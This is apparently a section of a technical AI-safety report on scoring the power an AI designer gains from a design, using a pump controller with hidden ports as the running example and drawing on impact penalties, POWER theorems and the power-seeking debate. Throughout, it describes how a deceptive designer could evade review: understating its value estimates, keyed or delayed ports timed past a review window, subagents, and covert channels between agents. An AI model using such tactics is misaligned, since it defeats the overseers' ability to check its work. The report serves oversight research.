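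These experiments are old and used small agents, and later research mostly changed parts of the method. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derived a similar penalty from the assumption that people will want an unknown second task done in the same surroundings. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviewed this family of methods and concluded that the field still needed a better baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaced the agent's own value estimates with scores from outside overseers and adjusted the penalty's weight during use.

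### Turner's revision for more capable agents

In 2020 Turner also revised the formula for agents far more capable than the ones in these games. He began with survival as the only auxiliary goal, giving the agent an auxiliary reward of 1 while it is switched on and 0 otherwise. The ability to survive looks like a good proxy for power, because it increases when an agent gathers resources or escapes deactivation.

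He then described how a very capable agent could avoid the penalty. The agent builds a machine that watches its behaviour. Whenever the agent starts to pursue survival as a goal, the machine limits it to its original prospects. Its attainable utility for survival, which is all the penalty measures, never changes, so the agent incurs no penalty however much power it gains for its real task.

Turner's solution was to use the task reward R itself as the auxiliary goal, so that the penalty applies to any increase in the agent's ability to obtain R. The agent then maximises R minus the penalty. Because subtracting a penalty can only lower the total, the agent's attainable utility for this penalised reward can never exceed its attainable utility for R, so limiting its attainable utility for R limits both.

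Three further changes led to what he numbered equation 5:

penalty = λ × max(E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

Here V is attainable utility for the task reward, s′ is the state that follows the action, and s″ is the state that follows doing nothing. The formula leaves out the agent's immediate reward because it is meant to penalise gains in power, not success at the task. Taking the maximum with 0 removes the penalty for decreases, so the agent is free to use up a one-off opportunity or follow a mild plan.

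The denominator is how much the agent loses by wasting one step. Turner worried that the original version, which divides by the agent's total attainable utility, would shrink the penalty as the agent grew stronger. He thought moving from 0.9 to 0.99 of the possible utility was a much bigger gain in power than moving from 0.5 to 0.9, since the last few points probably require taking power away from people. A strong agent loses little by wasting a step, so dividing by that small loss keeps the penalty large.

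Turner tried equation 5 on the Correction level. The earlier one-step agent had disabled its off-switch and finished the level whenever λ was 1 or less. With equation 5, the agent resisted correction only when λ was 0.125 or less. The earlier agent was penalized substantially only when it reached the goal, which eliminated all its auxiliary values. The new agent is penalized for each step of its best plan before the goal, and these penalties quickly outweigh a reward of 1. A wider range of λ is therefore safe, but the level has only about 19 states. Turner left open whether equation 5 would still allow useful work in richer settings, and Stuart Armstrong, who also works on limiting AI impact, pointed out that an agent could escape the penalty by building a subagent.

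### What the reviewer doesn't have

AUP runs inside the agent, which supplies the value estimates, and the agent's developers know the task reward because they wrote it. The reviewer of a pump controller has neither the estimates nor the reward. The SafeLife agent needed a million steps of practice to estimate one auxiliary value, and a water company will not let an AI practise on its pump for that long. The reviewer could ask the designing AI for its estimates, but an AI that wanted to keep the open port would have a reason to give low ones.

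Using the designer's own reward doesn't help much either. Suppose its developers trained it with a reward of 1 for each controller that passes the tests. The sealed, open-port, keyed-port and timed controllers all earn 1, and none of them helps the designer earn more after delivery, so all four add nothing to its power by this measure. Turner's solution works for an agent whose goal is the written reward, but the reviewer worries about a designer that wants something else. Turner has since called it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an AI's goals, and now describes reward as a signal that adjusts a model during training. This view weakens the case for equation 5 even for agents.

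The reviewer therefore has to go back to a list of auxiliary goals (or random goals as a stand-in for unknown ones), which reopens the loophole. If the designer knows that the reviewer scores only the ability to stop pumps, it can submit a port that accepts only "slow".

Turner's point about scaling is easier to apply here. In the earlier example with several pumps, successive ports added 0.25, 0.15 and 0.06 to POWER. A reviewer could divide each gain by the gap that remained between POWER and its maximum of 1 before that port was added. The three ports then close 50%, 60% and 64% of the gap, so the third no longer looks harmless.

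The weight λ also has a counterpart, the highest score the reviewer will accept. Turner suggested starting with a large λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. He thought this would be safe if the formula penalised catastrophic plans at least, say, ten times as heavily as reasonable ones. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good weights may be so narrow that someone lowering λ in steps skips over it, going from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. A reviewer who starts with a strict limit and relaxes it until a useful design passes runs the same risk.

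### Choosing a baseline

In the gridworlds, an agent that compares everything with the starting state is penalized for natural change, even the movement of a clock's hands, so it blocks the pallet. An agent that compares everything with what would have happened if it had never acted is penalized for the rescued vase as long as the vase is intact, so it puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Comparing each action with one step of inaction solves both problems because the baseline resets at every step.

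But resetting the baseline also means that old damage stops counting. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. An agent that looks ahead is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door later. From then on, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The researchers recommend running the baseline from the beginning instead.

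The two groups also disagree about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues want a safe course of action, and they point out that doing nothing while driving on a motorway is not safe. Krakovna and colleagues want whatever would happen by default, good or bad, since the agent isn't responsible for that. A reviewer might reasonably use either, because a default baseline shows how much this purchase would add to the designer's reach, and a safe one shows how much reach the company could have avoided giving it.

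#### Three baselines for a design

For designs, building nothing corresponds roughly to the starting state. A human reference design is much like inaction throughout, because it represents a world in which the AI never took part. The average of designs that meet the specification is closest to one step of inaction, because the project still goes ahead and only the designer's particular choice is removed.

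The table shows the open-port controller's score under several versions of these baselines, with POWER computed for independent uniform rewards and empowerment measured in bits. As before, the designer makes a single choice, and its result is permanent. The designer holds the key to the keyed port.

| Baseline | Score in POWER | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Build nothing, and the pump stays off | 0.25 | 1.58 |
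| Build nothing, and an old controller with an open port stays in use | 0 | 0 |
| A sealed human design | 0.25 | 1.58 |
| A human design that lets anyone run or stop the pump | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| The average of the four compliant controllers | 0.125 | 0.79 |

A reviewer who rejects anything above 0.1 on POWER would reject the controller under three of these baselines and approve it under the other two. The zero in the second row reflects access the designer already has.

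The average depends on who supplies the designs. If nine in ten have a port that the designer can use, the open-port controller scores only 0.025. Turner thought that even a random action could serve as the inaction baseline, unless it systematically helped the agent gain power. A pool of designs generated by the designer, or by copies of it, could have that effect. Human designs are safer, although human engineers may have copied an insecure industry standard.

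With plain subtraction, a fixed baseline can't change the order of two designs, because it changes both scores by the same amount. It only affects which designs fall under the limit. A reviewer who just wants the compliant design with the smallest reach can skip the baseline.

That convenience disappears if the reviewer copies AUP and compares attainable utility goal by goal. The reviewer could then average the changes with their signs, count only the increases (as in equation 5), or ignore the signs (as in the original AUP). For goals that concern only the pump's condition at the end of the year, the results are:

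| Controller and baseline | Signed average | Increases only | Signs ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open port, against the sealed controller | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Timed, against the sealed controller | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Open port, against no pump running | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Timed, against no pump running | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sealed, against no pump running | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Ignoring the signs makes the timed controller look worse than the open port when the baseline is the sealed controller. When the baseline is no pump running, ignoring them makes the sealed controller look worst, because it runs the pump. Counting only the increases ranks the open port worst in both cases, and also detects the timed stop if the baseline is a working pump. It seems the better choice for a reviewer who wants to catch both. But it also penalizes the designer for ordinary usefulness, as the last row shows,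 so it needs a baseline that already does the job.

#### Updates and second attempts

Designs often arrive as a series of updates, and comparing each version only with the last approved one can miss a large total increase. In the open door example, suppose the first update adds a port that obeys a command with a probability of 25%, and three more updates raise this to 50%, 75% and 100%. Each update adds about 0.06 to POWER and stays under a limit of 0.1, although the designer ends up with the full 0.25. Comparing each version with the original baseline would catch this at the second update, when the total increase exceeds the limit.

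A rejected designer may also try again. Suppose the company would approve a similar controller from the same designer a week later. With one step a day and γ = 0.99, the designer's POWER after a rejection is 1/2 + 0.99⁷/4, or about 0.73, so the score of the port under review drops from 0.25 to 0.017. The one-step version of Correction has the same flaw, because the agent could disable the off-switch a step later. The baseline therefore has to exclude later ports from the same designer.

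### Gaining power compared with what?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in an exchange with Turner about equation 5. In Turner's account, an action has an impact only when it changes someone's beliefs about what they can attain. But an agent that plans perfectly in a world without chance foresees everything, so its beliefs never change. Turner agreed and extended the point to worlds with chance, where luck may raise or lower such an agent's attainable utility but the expected change is zero. He called this the conservation of expected attainable utility. In a sense, the agent always had the power it later uses. Turner said this made him more pessimistic about finding a clean definition of "don't gain power".

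In the pump example, suppose the designer expects a 30% chance that the company will approve the open-port controller. Ignoring discounting, the designer's POWER before the decision is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.575. Approval raises it by 0.175 and rejection lowers it by 0.075, so the average change is zero. If the designer had been 90% sure of approval, approval would raise its POWER by only 0.025. A score that compared the designer's POWER before and after the decision would therefore fall as the designer got better at predicting the reviewer.

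The option score avoids this because it compares approval with rejection, and that difference is 0.25 whatever the designer expected. But the reviewer must specify the comparison, and the table of baselines shows how much the score depends on that choice.

Another option is to use the reviewer's beliefs instead of the designer's. Shah suggested looking at settings with several agents, where no agent can model the rest of the world perfectly. The reviewer is such an agent, and its beliefs change when it reads a design. For example, it might estimate the designer's POWER at 0.5 before seeing the open port and at 0.75 afterwards.

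This works for the open port but not for the keyed one. A reviewer who misses the keyed port leaves the estimate at 0.5 and gives a score of zero, although the designer's real POWER has risen to 0.75. If the reviewer suspects that one in ten controllers that look sealed has a hidden port, the estimate becomes 0.525 for every such controller, so it doesn't help to identify the ones with hidden ports. Shah had already criticised versions of AUP that measure power against less informed beliefs for making no use of what the AI itself understands.

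The reviewer's beliefs can also change for reasons unrelated to the design, such as news that the designer now has a network connection. Conservation applies to the reviewer too, since a well-calibrated reviewer can't expect an inspection to raise its estimate on average. The reviewer's beliefs are therefore usable only if the reviewer first takes in everything it knows and then uses the same beliefs for both worlds. The score is then the reviewer's best estimate of the difference between the two worlds, and it misses anything the reviewer hasn't noticed.

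### Options that open years later

The weight given to a port that opens late depends on γ, which Krakovna and colleagues interpret as the probability that the process continues for another step. The 2019 gridworlds use γ = 0.996, which under this interpretation means that the process lasts 250 steps on average.

The length of a step matters as much as γ. Suppose a port opens after five years and γ = 0.996. With daily steps, the port keeps less than a thousandth of its value after discounting, and its score falls from 0.25 to about 0.0002. With yearly steps, it keeps 98% and scores 0.245. A reviewer who took this γ from the gridworlds without considering the length of a step could get either score.

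Interpreting γ as a chance of continuing at least lets the reviewer estimate it from how long the port will remain useful to the designer. If AI models stay in service for a year on average, the five-year port scores about 0.002. But if a successor model inherits the key, the relevant lifetime is the pump's, and a pump that lasts 20 years on average gives a score of about 0.19. The reviewer therefore has to decide whether "the designer" means one model or a line of models, which here changes the score by a factor of more than 100.

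A fixed waiting period is an alternative. Turner thought that comparing "act, then wait a week" with "just wait a week" would penalise all the classic AI catastrophe scenarios. But a designer that knew the waiting period could set the port to open a day after the period ended.

Setting γ very close to 1 catches late ports but makes the problem of second attempts worse. Turner and colleagues proved in the SafeLife paper that, with rewards between 0 and 1, if an agent can certainly get from one state to another in k steps, moving there at once can't raise its attainable utility for any goal by more than (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), or 1 − γᵏ as an average per step. For a designer that can get its port approved a week later (k = 7), the per-step limit is 0.068 when γ = 0.99 and 0.007 when γ = 0.999. A reviewer who raises γ without excluding second attempts from the baseline will therefore get a lower score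 for the same port.

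## Scoring when the designer's goals are unknown

Most of the POWER figures so far assume that the designer assigns each pump condition an independent random value between 0 and 1. Nobody thinks this describes a real AI, but a reviewer who doesn't know the designer's goal has to assume something. The main choices are to average over many goals, take the worst case, or guess the actual one. For the open-port controller, these choices can give scores as far apart as 0 and 1.

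### Average, worst case and best guess

Let n, s and o be the rewards that the designer's goal gives to a pump that runs normally, runs slowly or stops. As before, the designer chooses once and the result is permanent. With the sealed controller the designer gets n. With the open port it gets the highest of the three, so its gain is

max(n, s, o) − n

Averaged over uniform random goals, the port adds the 1/4 found earlier, but the gain varies widely between goals. The port adds nothing for the third of goals where "normal" is already the best condition, and an average of 3/8 for the rest.

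A more cautious reviewer looks for the goal with the largest gain. A designer that values only "stop" gets 0 from the sealed controller and 1 from the open port. The worst-case score is therefore 1, the highest possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The reviewer could also guess the designer's goals. If the AI's developers trained it to keep water flowing, the reviewer might assume that it wants only normal pumping, which gives a score of 0. A reviewer who is 95% sure of this, and assigns the other 5% to a designer that values only "stop", gets a score of 0.05. This is again an average, but someone has to justify the weights.

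The worst case is easy to calculate and requires no weights. When the baseline has a single fixed result, the worst-case gain equals the largest increase the designer could cause in the probability of any set of conditions. For example, a port that has a 25% chance of obeying a command, and otherwise leaves the pump running normally, scores 0.25.

But the worst-case score distinguishes poorly between designs. A port that can only slow the pump scores 1, just like the open port, because some possible designer values only "slow". If the baseline is no pump running, even the sealed controller scores 1, because a designer that values only pumping gains 1 from it. The reviewer could consider only goals that would hurt somebody, such as stopping the pump, but this requires a list of harmful goals.

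The average has a different weakness. It depends on how the random goals spread their rewards. If each goal values exactly one condition, chosen at random, the open port's average gain is 2/3. If all rewards fall between 0.45 and 0.55, because the designer hardly cares what the pump does, the average gain is 0.025. Both assumptions treat the conditions equally, so equal treatment isn't enough to determine the average.

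### A vote among relabelled goals

Turner and colleagues looked for conclusions about POWER, their measure of average attainable value, that hold for most goal distributions rather than just one. They mainly use symmetry, checking whether swapping the labels of some states in pairs shows that one set of options contains a copy of another.

Suppose one controller keeps the pump stopped permanently, and another has a port that lets the designer choose "normal" or "slow". Neither controller's set of outcomes includes the other's. But if "stopped" and "slow" swap labels, the first controller's only outcome becomes "slow", so the second controller's options contain a relabelled copy of the first's.

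Any goal that favours the controller that keeps the pump off must rank "stopped" highest. If "stopped" and "slow" swap rewards, "slow" becomes the highest, and the new goal favours the port. This swap turns each goal that favours the off controller into a different goal that favours the port, so at least as many relabelled goals favour the port as favour the off controller. For example, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 can be assigned to the three conditions in six ways, of which four favour the port and two favour the off controller.

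The theorem extends this to distributions over goals. Relabelling can turn any distribution with bounded rewards into other versions of itself. If the options in state A contain a relabelled copy of every option in state B that could be the uniquely best choice for some goal, then at least as many versions give A more POWER as give B more, at every discount rate. If the rewards are also independent and identically distributed, relabelling doesn't change the distribution, so A has at least as much POWER as B under that distribution.

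The result depends on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can see which state it is in.
- The agent plans perfectly. Turner and colleagues point out an odd consequence, which is that anyone who could pick the winning lottery ticket counts as having the power to win.
- The copy is exact, including the probabilities of chance events. They acknowledge that such symmetries are hard to satisfy.
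- Every relabelled version has one vote. They note that some versions may be likelier than others in practice.

A reviewer should also be careful when comparing more than two designs, because a different set of goals may form the majority in each comparison. By this kind of vote, the open port beats the two-way port, which beats the off controller. Yet the three designs don't fall strictly in that order under any single goal. If "stopped" is the best condition under a goal, the off controller is as good as the open port, and if another condition is best, the two-way port is as good as the open port.

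The vote also gives equal weight to a designer that wants the pump to run slowly and one that wants it stopped. This may be a fair way to express ignorance about the designer, but the difference matters to the water company.

### Why some designs have no ranking

Turner and colleagues assume that goals add up discounted rewards over time. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) aims for a more general account of when agents seek power, using decision trees in which an agent moves through choices and chance events to a final outcome. Each strategy produces a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome, and an agent's power depends on the set of lotteries it can choose from.

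Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that there are finitely many outcomes, at least three. He draws the agent's utilities at random, in a way that treats all outcomes alike, leaves every assignment of utilities possible, and gives zero probability to an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. He assumes nothing else about the draw, so the utilities need not be uniformly distributed or independent.

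He then compares positions in four ways and proves how a random agent would choose between them.

| How the larger set relates to the smaller | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| It includes the smaller set and more | Is more likely to choose the larger set |
| It extends beyond the smaller set in every direction | Almost certainly chooses the larger set |
| It includes a relabelled copy of the smaller set and more | Is at least as likely to choose the larger set |
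| It extends beyond a relabelled copy in every direction | Is more likely to choose the larger set |

Many pairs of positions satisfy none of these conditions. In a simple case of overlap, a slow port offers "normal" or "slow", and a stop port offers "normal" or "stop". Neither set includes the other. Relabelling makes the sets equal, and a random agent is equally likely to prefer either port. But to a designer that values only "stop", the stop port is worth 1 and the slow port is worth 0.

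Even relabelling fails in some cases. The example in Tarsney's proof works with any number of outcomes, and for three pump conditions it gives two odd controllers, a veto controller and a nudge controller. With the veto controller, the designer names a condition to rule out, and the other two each have a probability of 1/2. With the nudge controller, the designer names a condition to encourage, which then has a probability of 3/5, while the other two have 1/5 each.

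The two sets of lotteries overlap, because with either controller the designer can give every condition a probability of 1/3 by naming one at random. But the veto controller can't raise any condition's probability above 1/2, and the nudge controller can't lower any below 1/5. Relabelling the conditions doesn't change these limits, because both controllers already treat all three alike.

The table shows how much each controller adds over the sealed one. In the second and third columns of figures, the single good or bad condition is equally likely to be any of the three.

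| Controller | Uniform random goals | One condition is good, the rest worthless | One condition is worthless, the rest good | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open port | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Veto | 0.125 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Nudge | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.8 |

Tarsney calls an agent "easy to please" if it finds most outcomes very good. Such an agent mainly wants to avoid the few bad ones, so it prefers the veto. A "hard to please" agent wants to make its few good outcomes more likely, so it prefers the nudge. Both kinds of goal are compatible with complete impartiality between outcomes (more precisely, Tarsney's conditions allow distributions that come as close as you like to these two). He concludes that a ranking of all possible positions must use some information about the agent's goals to correctly predict which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

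The reviewer can still calculate a number. Tarsney considers a natural one, the highest probability that an agent can give to each possible set of outcomes, averaged over all the sets. It is about 0.69 for the veto controller and 0.65 for the nudge controller, but hard-to-please designers would choose the nudge controller. A reviewer who set a limit of 0.11 on POWER with uniform goals would likewise reject the veto and approve the nudge, although the nudge is worth more to a designer with one overriding aim. If the reviewer fears that kind of designer, the uniform average is the wrong one to use.

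#### The exception for absolute power

Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could get absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery over outcomes, so no other position is better for any goal. Near-absolute power is almost as good, because expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities.

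He therefore thinks the gaps in the ranking matter less if future AI agents have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If they instead live in a world of many strong actors, where seeking power is risky and rules out some things they want, the theory may predict little about their behaviour.

The open port gives the designer absolute power over one pump, so it scores at least as high as any other controller for any goal that concerns only that pump's final condition. Even if the port carried out commands only 99% of the time, no other controller could score more than 0.01 higher. This exception is narrow, because if the designer also cares about a second pump, a port on one pump again can't be ranked against a port on the other without some information about the designer's goals.

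### Objections from Gallow and Thorstad

These theorems are part of a debate about instrumental convergence, the claim that some things, such as survival and resources, are useful for so many goals that most intelligent agents would pursue them. Critics have mostly disputed the inference that agents would pursue these things because they are useful.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow separates the claim that power would be valuable to have from the claim that an agent will seek it. He writes that being a billionaire would help him with his own aims, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. He also argues that if "power" just means a cost-free ability to pursue one's ends, it is useful by definition, and so are cost-free birthday candles.

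Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly sampled desires. He assumes that each possible world has the same expected value to the agent, that values above and below this are equally likely, and that the agent's desire for one world gives no information about its desire for another. In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. But he finds that the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its present desires, and acts that allow more choices later.

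The last of these applies to the pump. Suppose the designer chooses among the four original controllers, holds the key to the keyed port, and may care which controller delivers a result as well as what the pump does. There are eight possible endings: three from each of the two controllers with ports, and one each from the sealed and timed controllers. If the designer's desires are random in Gallow's sense, each ending is equally likely to be its favourite, so it submits a controller with a port three times in four.

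Gallow warns that this bias towards having more choices is not the same as a bias towards staying alive. In one of his examples, the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Many possible plans begin with roulette and only one takes the safe option at once, so under his assumptions an agent that commits to a plan in advance will probably play.

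In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that most random goals make control over the future very valuable, so most agents would acquire it early and use it later. Gallow replied that he wasn't at all confident what randomly sampled desires would lead to in that decision. The objection has some force. Even when any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one, most of the best plans can begin with the same step, as the count of pump endings shows.

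David Thorstad goes further in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), where he criticizes the theorems for assuming almost nothing about an AI's developers, who will try to give it good goals. He also finds it odd to suppose that an agent clever enough to disempower humanity is simple enough to be described by a basic model of reward. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he adds that agents have several goals at once. For example, money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

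His sharpest objection is that a count of relabelled goals gives little information about an AI that people have trained with reasonable care. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values gives a relabelled goal under which he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do greatly increases the number of relabelled goals that favour crime without making him much more likely to commit one.

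Thorstad also objects to counting states. In Turner and colleagues' model, most goals favour avoiding shutdown because shutdown is a single state with no way out. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the AI can move between freely but can't leave. If the network is large enough, the symmetry theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If this works, the shutdown problem has an easy solution. But if a sensible AI would treat all of Dreamland as one dull outcome, then counting states is a poor guide to what an AI would do.

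Turner and colleagues had already accepted that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney answers the charge of triviality by noting that an agent may make sacrifices or take risks to reach a more powerful position. For instance, a designer that values only "stop" has a 60% chance of getting it with the nudge controller, so it would accept any risk of total failure below 40% in exchange for the open port. But Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems have anything like random goals. The critics seem right on that point, and the theorems can't establish what goals real systems have.

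### Predicting behaviour and scoring a design

Gallow's distinction helps a reviewer, because the option score concerns power that is valuable to have, whether or not anyone seeks it. Some of the drawbacks he mentions also no longer apply, since the designer has already done the work of including an open port by the time the reviewer sees it.

A high score also isn't evidence of intent, because having power is different from seeking it. Turner and colleagues give an example with two moves. One leads to a position from which the agent can settle in any of three states, and the other leads more directly to two of those states. With uniform random goals and a very patient agent, the first position has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3, but the second move is best for two thirds of the goals. POWER is an average, so large gains for a few goals can outweigh small losses for many.

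Thorstad's objection to relabelled goals affects the average score. If real AI systems almost never have stopping pumps as a goal, the expected gain from the open port is below 1/4 and may be closer to 0.05. The objection doesn't change the worst-case score, because a designer that valued only "stop" would still gain 1, however rare such designers are. Their rarity matters when the reviewer decides how strict to be, because a limit on the worst-case score will also prevent honest designers from including useful ports.

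Using better information about goals is difficult. As evidence of moral understanding, Thorstad reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is evidence against the crudest stories about AI systems that follow instructions literally, but it is weak evidence about how a model would use a port that nobody else was watching, because a model that planned to misuse the port could give the same answer.

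The Dreamland objection is, if anything, worse for scoring than for prediction. The three indicator lights from an earlier example work like a small Dreamland, and they can also lower the score of a design with a real port. Suppose the sealed baseline has the lights, and the new design adds an open port. If the reviewer draws a separate reward for every combination of lights and pump condition, POWER rises from 8/9 to 24/25. The score is only 0.07, which would pass a limit of 0.1, compared with 0.25 without the lights. As before, the reviewer can fix this by leaving irrelevant differences out of the goals.

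### Results that hold for every goal

Some conclusions avoid these difficulties because they don't depend on a goal distribution. The simplest comes from set inclusion, which was also Oberman's starting point. If a designer keeps every option it had under the baseline, no goal becomes harder for it to achieve. The slow port leaves the designer every option it has with the sealed controller, and the open port leaves it every option it has with the slow port, so the reviewer can put the three in order without discussing the designer's motives.

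Under Tarsney's stricter condition, every designer with any preference about the pump would gain from replacing the nudge controller with the open port. The nudge controller can't reduce the probability of any pump condition below 1/5, so the open port extends beyond it in every direction. The veto controller doesn't meet Tarsney's condition because it can rule out a pump condition completely, and a designer that only wants to avoid one pump condition would gain nothing from switching to the open port.

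#### Reports that reveal more

A design may also send information to its designer. For example, the pump controller might report to the AI whether the town's demand for water is low, medium or high. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell called one source of information more informative than another if someone who had the first source's signal could reproduce the second's from it, perhaps by adding random noise. He proved that this holds exactly when the first source is at least as valuable to every decision-maker, whatever their goals and prior beliefs.

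A report that distinguishes all three levels of demand is more informative in this sense than one that only gives "high" or "not high", because merging two levels turns the full report into the shorter one. But "high or not" and "low or not" can't be ranked this way, because neither can be worked out from the other. Which one is more useful depends on what the designer wants to do. This is much the same problem as with the slow port and the stop port.

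Tarsney connects information to power. If information takes no resources to receive, the recipient can always ignore it and act as they would have anyway, so it never removes a lottery from the set they can choose from. A designer who receives a report of this kind therefore has at least as much power, in the sense of set inclusion, as without it.

#### A limit on the gain from information

Blackwell's ordering shows which source is better, but not by how much. In 2012, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Smith proved a limit on the gain. They work on quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that measures how much a system reveals about its secrets.

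Let x be the secret, here the level of demand, and let π(x) be the probability that the designer gives it beforehand. The controller sends report y with probability C(y|x). The designer then takes an action w and receives g(w, x), which the theorem requires to be zero or more. Without the report, the best it can expect is

V₀ = max over w of Σₓ π(x) g(w, x)

With the report, it can choose a different action for each y:

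V₁ = Σ over y of [max over w of Σₓ π(x) C(y|x) g(w, x)]

The theorem is that

V₁ ≤ V₀ × Σ over y of [max over x of C(y|x)]

The proof replaces C(y|x), for each report y, with its highest value over all secrets x. This can't reduce the total, because no gain is negative. That highest value doesn't depend on x, so it moves outside the inner sum, leaving V₀.

The last factor doesn't involve π or g, so the reviewer can calculate it without knowing what the designer wants or already suspects. People call this a capacity theorem because the factor's base-2 logarithm is a capacity in bits. If each level of demand always produces the same report, the factor is the number of different reports. The full report can then multiply the designer's expected gain by at most 3, and the "high or not" report can multiply it by at most 2. If the full report is instead right 80% of the time and gives each wrong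 level 10% of the time, the factor is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

The limit can be exact. For example, if the three levels are equally likely and the designer gains 1 for guessing the level correctly, its expected gain is 1/3 without a report, 2/3 with a report of only whether the level is high, and 1 with the full report.

The theorem limits only the proportional gain, so a factor of 3 could mean a rise from 0.01 to 0.03 or from 0.3 to 0.9. It fails if a wrong guess can lose value. Suppose a correct guess wins 1 and a wrong one loses 0.5. With three equally likely levels, the bet is worth 1/3 − 2/3 × 0.5 = 0 without a report and 1 with the full report, so no finite factor can limit the gain. The limit also weakens with long use, because a month of daily three-way reports allows 3³⁰ different sequences, or about 200 trillion.

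Both Blackwell's theorem and the capacity theorem assume the designer has the same actions with and without the report, which is the more serious restriction for the pump. They cover gains from information but not from new controls. The open port may give the designer no information, yet a designer that values only "stop" goes from 0 to 1 when the company installs the port, so no factor of this kind could limit its gain. Set inclusion covers new controls, but it gives only the direction of the change, not its size.

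## Scoring when the designer's future actions are unknown

The reviewer could easily compare the open port with other controllers because they knew the designer could use it only to send one of three commands. A real designer might also persuade an engineer to press a button, exploit a flaw in the pump's electronics, or do something nobody at the water company has thought of. The reviewer can handle unknown goals by averaging over them or by assuming the worst one. Neither approach works for unknown actions, because the reviewer would first have to describe them.

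### Why a weaker reviewer can't complete the list

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge could not write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and an editor told him that nobody else could either. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article about reasoning about agents smarter than oneself, uses the chess computer Deep Blue to explain the difficulty. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play equally well by making those moves, so its programmers had to give up predicting them. But they still knew that it would try to win. As a player gets smarter, an observer should be less confident about its next move but more confident about the result of the game.

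Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer gives each a probability of 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks moves at random with those probabilities. The observer's predictions for the two players' next moves are identical, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes a strange move, it is probably a blunder, but if Deep Blue makes one, the observer has probably missed something. A reviewer who finds an odd component in a controller can reason the same way, and should suspect a purpose more strongly if the designer is very capable.

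Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans. This matters less for an option score than it might seem, because the score requires a list of what the designer could do, not a prediction of what it will do. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can make a complete list of Deep Blue's legal moves. But a weak player would fail to find the best plan among them, so an estimate of Deep Blue's power based on the weak player's best plan would be too low.

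Outside chess, the reviewer's list of the AI's possible actions is also a problem, because it may be incomplete. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article for the reference site Arbital, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when an observer can't hold all its possible strategies in mind and so can't say precisely what it can and can't do. This depends on the setting. A novice can't foresee all of a chess program's strategies on the board, but knows that the program won't knock the board over. An AI that is less competent overall than people can still surprise them if it searches among strategies they rarely consider, so even a reviewer who is more capable than the AI can't assume that the list is complete.

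A list may be enough in very simple settings. In tic-tac-toe, for example, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. The pump looks similarly simple, with three conditions and a few commands. But Yudkowsky warns that every game and every computer is part of the real world. In his example, a tic-tac-toe program might switch its transistors in a pattern that turns them into a radio, reach the internet, and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

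A more ordinary oversight could occur if testers ran hundreds of AI agents, each meant to work alone, on computers that share a folder for temporary files. The agents could leave messages for one another in that folder. Testers who listed each agent's possible actions in advance would probably leave out "ask the other agents", even though they had set up every computer themselves.

The problem is harder when the reviewer sees an action but doesn't recognise what it would do. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of showing someone from the 10th century the exact blueprint of an air conditioner. They wouldn't expect it to cool a house, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor. A reviewer in this position could list the designer's best action and still score it as having no effect.

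The article also gives reasons to doubt that agents can always surprise us like this. Chemists know their field well enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, can turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The article leaves open whether engineers could restrict an AI's channels until its remaining options were "too small and flat" to matter, and whether the highest reasonable probability of success is nearer 20% or 80%. The pump's reviewer probably knows more about what results are possible than about what methods the designer could use. The motor has a maximum speed and the pipe has a maximum flow, whatever the designer does with the controller.

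### Why the error can have either sign

An incomplete list of the designer's future actions always makes each level of power too low, but the option score is the difference between these levels, and it can come out too high. The reviewer therefore can't treat the score as a minimum and confidently reject anything above the limit.

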